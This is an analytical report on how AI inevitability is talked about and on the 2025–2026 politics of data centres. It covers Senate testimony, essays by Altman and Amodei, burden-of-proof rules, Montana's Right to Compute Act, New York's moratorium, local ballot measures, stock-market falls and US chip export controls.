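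Three studies examine how people talk about AI as inevitable. In one, Leach analyzed 15 hours of testimony from US Senate hearings and sorted passages, most about three lines long, by theme. Three beliefs kept recurring: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies serve American values by building it.

William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can read the algorithms and send the software anywhere in the world. Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Dally was right about algorithms and software, but the chips his company sells have to be physically shipped. Altman contrasted giving people time to get used to AI with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach objects that this leaves out the option of not building it.

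Leach gives representative examples instead of counts, so we can't tell how often witnesses spoke this way. She also focused on ideas that favored the industry or drew on familiar visions of progress, so she may have passed over testimony that did neither. The study is good evidence that senators and executives shared this language, but weaker evidence that the executives persuaded the senators.

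Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two essays that appeared within weeks of each other in 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett used close reading, which means examining a text's wording and what it leaves out, and found the same four techniques in both:

- The writer distances himself from AI hype and then makes sweeping predictions.
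- AI appears as the next stage in a long history of progress.
- The writer admits risks, but the admission doesn't change the optimistic conclusion.
- The companies seem indispensable, although the essays hardly mention their commercial interests.

Amodei, for example, criticizes AI leaders who talk like prophets, and then predicts cures for most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.

Some of Barkett's interpretations go too far. Altman wrote that the path to the Intelligence Age "is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett takes the word "path" to imply a destination that exists whatever anyone chooses, but Altman lists human will among the things needed to get there. Barkett also thinks Altman's phrase "deep learning worked" hides the choices behind the technology. Companies did choose to pursue deep learning, but the phrase describes the result, which they could not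 choose.

Barkett argues that two competitors with such different styles would probably not write such similar essays unless their companies' position pushed them to. That is possible, but Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so the two men may have developed similar ways of thinking about AI there. Comparing essays by the heads of other AI companies would help separate these explanations. Barkett acknowledges that shared pressures or imitation may explain part of the similarity, and that the study has no evidence about how readers reacted.

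Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, found similar language among people who disagree about almost everything else. They chose one text from each of three groups and asked what future it describes, who gains and loses, what role science plays, and how much people can change:

| Group | Text | What will happen | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety campaigners | The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* | AI destroys humanity | A worldwide "off switch" for AI development |
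| Accelerationists | Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Technology and markets bring abundance | Regulation and pessimism |
| Critics of present harms | The Distributed AI Research Institute's research philosophy | AI deepens existing inequality | Research led by the communities it affects |

Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three views deterministic, but the safety campaigners and the critics are giving warnings, which assume that people can act on them. In the same way, a doctor who says that an infection will kill you unless you take an antibiotic isn't a fatalist. The study does show that each group treats its own remedy as the only one that could work, and this can keep governments from considering others.

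The study covers one text per group, too few to show what most members of a group believe. By its own account, it also doesn't establish how such ideas reach policymakers. It cites earlier research in which official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. Technology and Society looks for determinism in a 2025 video by Senator Bernie Sanders called "AI could wipe out the working class", though "could" allows for a different outcome.

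### Why a useful claim can still be true

Belief in inevitability is useful to AI companies because it can reassure investors, attract employees and make regulation seem pointless. Mechanize's essay ends with "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers."

Drago thinks this shows that the founders don't really believe automation is inevitable, because if they did, they wouldn't need to do anything about it. But the essay claims only that automation will come eventually, and someone who believes that can still have good reasons to make it happen sooner.

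A claim can benefit the person who makes it and still be true. A roofer who warns that your roof will leak earns money if you believe it, which is a good reason to get a second opinion, but someone still has to inspect the roof to find out whether the warning is true. Barkett makes the same distinction, writing that the point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong about AI.

A speaker's commercial interest matters most when others have to take the speaker's word for something, such as what an unreleased model can do, and much less when anyone can check the evidence, as with the history of the jet engine or Nvidia's published revenue. Critics have commercial interests too. Drago's company, for example, builds the kind of AI he recommends as an alternative to full automation. Having something to sell doesn't make a claim false. If it did, Mechanize's claim that full automation is inevitable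 and Drago's claim that it isn't would both be false, but one of them has to be true.

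## Who has to justify new computing capacity in law and politics, 2025–2026

Officials seldom know all of a data center's effects when they decide whether to approve it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who was supposed to provide it. American lawmakers have disagreed since 2025 about who that should be. A Montana law requires the government to justify limits on computing, while New York has stopped issuing some permits until it knows more about the effects of large data centers.

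### Three rules for the burden of proof

*Permissionless innovation* is the rule that people may try out a new technology unless someone makes a convincing case that it will seriously harm society. The policy analyst Thierer (2017) defended it in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything*, arguing that innovation does more than anything else for long-term human well-being and that people learn by trial and error. Thierer wants regulators to act on evidence of concrete harm instead of worst-case fears, and mostly to fix problems after they appear.

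The *precautionary principle* reverses this. Its supporters would hold a technology back until its developer shows that it is safe. *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes a Hawaii bill that would apply the principle to AI. Under the bill, the government would act before it was certain of a danger, and developers would have to show that their inventions cause no harm. Reason considers this a way to kill off any new technology.

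In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) compared precaution to treating AI as guilty until proven innocent. The comparison is a little unfair. Courts presume innocence because a wrongful conviction takes away someone's freedom, while a company that fails to get a permit can apply again or build elsewhere. Drug companies must already show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and few people call that unjust. Thierer also concedes that neither side has a widely accepted definition of harm, and that versions of the precautionary principle vary widely in strength.

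*The Reversal Test*, a 2006 paper by Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, proposes a rule for a different problem, *status quo bias*, the mistake of preferring an option because it is the current one. The paper cites a survey of two groups of California electricity customers, one of which had much more reliable service and paid higher rates. Asked to choose among six combinations of price and reliability, about 60 percent of each group chose what they already had, and fewer than 6 percent chose what the other group had.

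Bostrom and Ord's *reversal test* applies to anyone who thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad. If they think decreasing it would also be bad, they have to explain why the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less. Bostrom and Ord reason that a quantity can take many values and only a few of them are better than the amounts just above and below, so it would be a coincidence if the present amount were one of those few. They were defending the enhancement of human intelligence, but meant the test to apply to other reforms too.

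People can pass the test by showing that the change itself would cost too much, as with switching America to metric units, or that the possible losses are larger than the possible gains. The test is weaker for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point.

### One data center under each rule

Suppose a company wants to build a 100-megawatt data center outside a town. It would pay property tax, but the electric utility would have to build a new power line, and household bills might rise.

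| What people can show | Permissionless innovation | Precautionary principle | Reversal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills will rise sharply | Refuse, or make the company pay | Refuse, or make the company pay | The objectors have explained themselves |
| Bills will not rise | Allow | Allow | The objectors need another reason |
| Nobody knows | Allow, and fix problems later | Wait | Ask the objectors whether they want less computing than now |

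Thierer and the supporters of precaution disagree only when nobody knows whether a project will cause harm. The better rule then depends on how easily people can undo a mistake. A company can withdraw a faulty app within hours, but customers may spend decades paying for a power line built for a data center, even if the data center closes. The data center company could remove much of the disagreement by paying for the line in advance. Even under a permissive rule, it makes sense to require the company to disclose how much electricity it plans to use, because its neighbors don't have that information.

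Under the reversal test, the town would ask objectors whether they would welcome closing 100 megawatts of existing data centers. Those who say yes are consistent, since they think there is already too much capacity, but those who say no need a reason to think the present amount is best for the town. It could be, if the current power lines can supply the existing centers but not another one.

The test can also be hard for defenders of growth to pass. If they regard the current rate of growth as the status quo and oppose slowing it, they should say whether doubling the rate would be good and, if not, why companies have already arrived at the right one. A defender could reply that competition has adjusted the rate, because companies that build too much or too little lose money. Bostrom and Ord allow a similar argument about evolution and the size of the human heart. But competition adjusts construction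 only to the costs that companies pay, and neighbors bear some of the costs.

Bostrom and Ord's second version, the *double reversal test*, separates the drawbacks of making a change from the value of its result. In their example, a poison lowers everyone's intelligence, and people use gene therapy to restore it. Years later the poison disappears, which would leave people smarter than before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this, so the objection to enhancing intelligence can't have been to greater intelligence itself.

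In the data center version, a storm disables an old center, a company builds a replacement, and then engineers repair the old one. Few people would demolish the replacement just to restore the original amount of computing. But this is weaker evidence about whether to build than it is in the case of intelligence, because most of the money for a data center goes into constructing and equipping it, so a center can be worth keeping even if it wasn't worth building.

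### Montana's right to compute

Montana's governor, Greg Gianforte, signed a law close to Thierer's rule on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker*. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government limits on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The wording resembles *strict scrutiny*, the most demanding test American courts apply to laws that restrict basic rights such as free speech. The act covers hardware, infrastructure and software, and applies to permits and local ordinances as well as state laws.

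If the 100-megawatt center were in Montana, a county that wanted to block it would probably have to show a serious harm that no milder rule could prevent. A nighttime noise limit would be easier to defend than a ban. A pause to study the effects would be hard to defend, since the county would be admitting it didn't yet have the evidence.

But the act is weaker than its title suggests. Its list of compelling interests includes preventing common-law nuisances from data centers, such as constant noise that keeps neighbors awake. Higher electricity bills aren't traditionally a nuisance, so a county worried about them would need a different argument, though the list is open-ended. The act also doesn't require utilities to supply electricity. And because it protects against limits that infringe rights to property and free expression, a court would first have to decide whether refusing permission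 for an unbuilt data center infringes those rights.

Under an earlier draft of the act, only public health or safety counted as a compelling interest. Legislators removed that restriction, which gave governments more possible grounds for regulation. The draft also required operators to be able to shut down AI systems controlling critical infrastructure. Legislators replaced this with a requirement for a risk management policy.

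The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which supports right-to-compute laws, describes Montana as the first jurisdiction in the world to enact one. In New Hampshire, state legislator Keith Ammon has proposed adding a similar right to the state constitution.

### New York's pause

On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that took nearly the opposite approach. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), it would impose a one-year halt on state permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more while a state agency studied their effects. It would also create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers.

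Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it. On July 14 she issued an executive order of her own, the first statewide moratorium in the country. Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, explains how the two differ:

| | Executive order | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data center covered | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Length of pause | Until the state finishes its study, with no fixed deadline | One year |
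| New rates for data centers | No | Yes |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Awaiting the governor's decision |

The order is narrower than the word "moratorium" implies. It exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. Projects can also go ahead if the state had already marked their applications complete or if they need only local permits. The state had many projects to consider, with requests to connect data centers to the grid totaling nearly 12 gigawatts, more than 8 of which joined the queue in 2025.

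Hochul's order makes companies wait while the state does the research, and the state will then decide what to require of them. Companies don't have to prove that their data centers are harmless. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) reports that many local officials also intend to use their pauses to gather information and write guidelines.

The value of such a pause depends on what the study can discover. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a data center would do $40 million of net harm, and each year of delay costs $5 million. The expected harm from building immediately is 30 percent of $40 million, or $12 million. Even if the study never raises a false alarm, a one-year pause pays for itself only if the study has at least a 42 percent chance (5 ÷ 12) of finding the problem if there is one. A three-year pause would cost $15 million, which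 is more than even a perfect study could save. The lack of a deadline is therefore a weakness of Hochul's order.

The law firm Hodgson Russ predicted in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* that Hochul would veto the stricter bill by the end of the year. Dalban (2026) reported on December 2, in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, that the bill was on its way to the governor and that many upstate residents wanted her to sign it.

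Other states had tried to impose a moratorium on data centers before New York. Maine's legislature approved one earlier in 2026, but the governor vetoed it (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Most of the limits that took effect were local. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

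Turner Lee and West take a middle position in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, arguing that governments still have to hold the companies accountable. A pause only delays the decision about who should pay for the power line.

### Proving that the power is needed

Electric utilities have had to justify new capacity for much longer than data center owners have. In many states, a monopoly utility must convince a public commission that a new power plant is needed before charging customers for it. In December 2025, Georgia's commission voted 5–0 to let Georgia Power add about 10 gigawatts of capacity, mostly for data centers.

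To meet this requirement, the utility only has to show, with a forecast, that customers will want the electricity. It doesn't have to show that the computing is worth the cost to everyone else. The forecast therefore takes the place of a judgment about whether the computing capacity should be built. Households may help pay for unneeded power plants if the forecast is too high, and even if it is correct, they may pay more than they would have without the data centers.

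Voters changed who makes these decisions. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that, after campaigns about electricity bills, Democrats won two of the five seats on Georgia's commission in 2025 and a third in November 2026, and with it control. The new commissioners could demand contracts from data center companies before accepting a forecast, or make them bear the loss if they leave early.

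### The case for building

Defenders of construction argue that people notice what a data center takes from a town but overlook what the town loses by refusing it. Lorica thinks the usual argument about jobs is weak, because a finished center employs few people. Tax revenue is a better argument, since it can pay for schools and fire departments year after year. The case for building is strongest at an abandoned factory or a contaminated site that no other buyer wants. A data center company may be rich enough to clean up the site, which might otherwise sit unused for another ten years.

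Lorica also thinks data centers could become easier for the grid to handle. Some computing can wait until demand for electricity is low or move to another region, and on-site batteries or generators can supply power when demand peaks. A town could make these features a condition of its permit.

Christian Britschgi makes a broader case in *The Joys of Data Centers* (Reason, April 2026). He was replying to Senator Bernie Sanders, who called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on data center construction, partly because AI could eliminate many jobs. Britschgi points out that this objection assumes the technology will work. If it does, he argues, it could free people from dull and exhausting labor, and the profits would be an early sign of a more productive economy. He adds that data centers use a tiny share of the nation's water and bring less noise, traffic and fumes than almost any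 other use of the land.

His point about labor is a good one. Machines have taken over much unpleasant work, and few people want it back. Whether a particular worker gains depends on finding other work and on who receives the profits, but stopping construction would give up a lot to address either problem. The environmental claims are less convincing as an answer to local opponents. Water use that is small nationally can take a large share of a dry county's supply, and someone living beside a field will compare the noise with how quiet the field was before.

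Britschgi also credits data centers with almost all of the country's economic growth. Furman later estimated a far smaller effect, with the construction boom raising GDP by about 0.3 percent. Britschgi acknowledges that data centers' demand for electricity is enormous. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, cites research finding that data centers raise electricity prices, more for households than for businesses.

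Much of the defense is compatible with making companies pay for the costs they cause. Lorica warns towns not to give away their gains through subsidies. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico campaigned to end the sales tax exemption for data centers, which is projected to cost $3.3 billion. The exemption is justified only for data centers that wouldn't be built without it and are worth the lost revenue.

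### Congress, a court and the voters

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress.

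The bill targets what AI can do. Like earlier proposals to cap the size of training runs, such a ban could leave companies free to fill data centers with permitted models. It could still reduce construction, because some investors are paying for chips in the hope of much more powerful AI.

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. As in most civil cases, the plaintiffs have to prove their claims, a burden like the one Thierer would give them. They are trying to do so partly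 with these warnings, which are evidence that the leaders took the danger seriously but don't establish how large it is or that the companies broke the law.

Local voters didn't have to meet any such standard. On November 3, they decided 41 ballot measures about data centers and favored restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ruddock counts thirteen states instead of ten but describes nearly the same result. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Urbana and several other communities banned them entirely. A Wisconsin measure requires developers to win a majority vote for any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial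 projects.

Measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so these places are not a random sample. But in an October poll, 71 percent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers, so the opposition wasn't confined to a few towns. The new governors of Georgia and Maine had also called for pauses, and the governor-elect of Texas had urged the outgoing governor to impose one until the legislature could act. Ruddock adds that political groups favoring data centers spent millions to little effect, and that voters had many other concerns, including the cost of living.

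### What the market fall showed

Two days after the election, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4 percent, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq entered a correction, usually defined as a drop of at least 10 percent from a recent high. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the fall to voters' support for limits on data centers. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes the analyst Dan Ives's estimate that companies would now drop at least 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States. Ives also moved his forecast for when growth in technology companies' capital spending would peak from 2028 or 2029 to 2027.

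The selling is some evidence against the view that politics can't affect the buildout, because investors who expected the data centers to open on schedule whatever voters wanted would have had little reason to sell. Ives was worried, but he still expected the largest companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, so he was forecasting slower growth rather than an end to it.

A second fall, in the week ending November 20, had more to do with money. The Nasdaq lost 10 percent, its worst week since 2020. Kitson (2026) reported in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* that investors had already been uneasy in late October, when Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon said they would keep spending heavily on chips and data centers. Croucher cites a European Central Bank finding that most of the giant American cloud companies were now spending more than their businesses brought in.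 Gartner's projected revenue shortfall is a reason for the same doubt about this spending.

Revenue wasn't the only cause. Interest rates were high, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a personal scandal. IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026) reported that the company's shares fell 14 percent on the Friday after news of an investigation into its accounting. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang the following Monday, and prices began to recover.

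Lenders and shareholders also make companies justify new computing capacity, because a company that can't convince them of future profits has to build less. But they ask only whether a data center will make money, not how it will affect people nearby.

### Chip controls as a test of inevitability

The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China for several years, but Chinese companies could still use Nvidia's chips in data centers in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, a federal rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. This rule requires permission first, whereas Montana makes the government justify restrictions.

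The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This expected delay counts against the strongest inevitability claims, which imply that Moonshot could get the computing power elsewhere, from Chinese chip makers or smugglers, and keep to its schedule.

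This is only moderate evidence. Moonshot's forecast is secondhand and depends on a complete loss of access, which may not happen. The company could find better methods or persuade the Chinese government to give it more domestic chips. By early December, the rule had been in force for less than three weeks, too short to affect a schedule measured in months.

Even if the forecast is right, it shows that a government can decide who uses the chips, which is different from reducing their number. A data center in Malaysia that turns away Moonshot can rent the same machines to an American company, and should find one easily while chips are scarce. China would have less computing power and its rivals more, and the world total would stay about the same.

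Local limits on data centers have a similar problem. Economists call it *leakage* when activity restricted in one place moves to another. If New York turns away 1,000 megawatts of data centers and companies build 900 megawatts in other states instead, New York has protected its own water and power lines, but the world has only 100 megawatts less than it would have had. Leakage can also cross national borders. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said the day after the election that every large cloud company was considering whether to build outside the United States.

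How much leakage matters depends on the aim. A town that wants to keep its power bills down succeeds even if the data center opens fifty miles away. An American official who wants to slow Chinese AI may succeed even if every chip stays in use. Someone who wants to reduce carbon emissions or the risk from very powerful AI achieves little unless the total falls, and may increase emissions if the new site runs on coal.

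Over several years, chip controls could raise or lower the world's total computing capacity. Lost sales might lead Nvidia's suppliers to plan fewer factories. But China would have more reason to build its own, and the world could end up with two chip industries and more capacity than before.

Export controls show that a government could limit total computing power. Because so few companies make advanced chips, a government that can require licenses for some buyers could require them for all. That would take cooperation from the countries where the factories are, and much stricter checks on who is using the chips and for what. The United States has so far used its power over chips mainly to stay ahead of China, and that aim gives it a reason to want more computing power at home.
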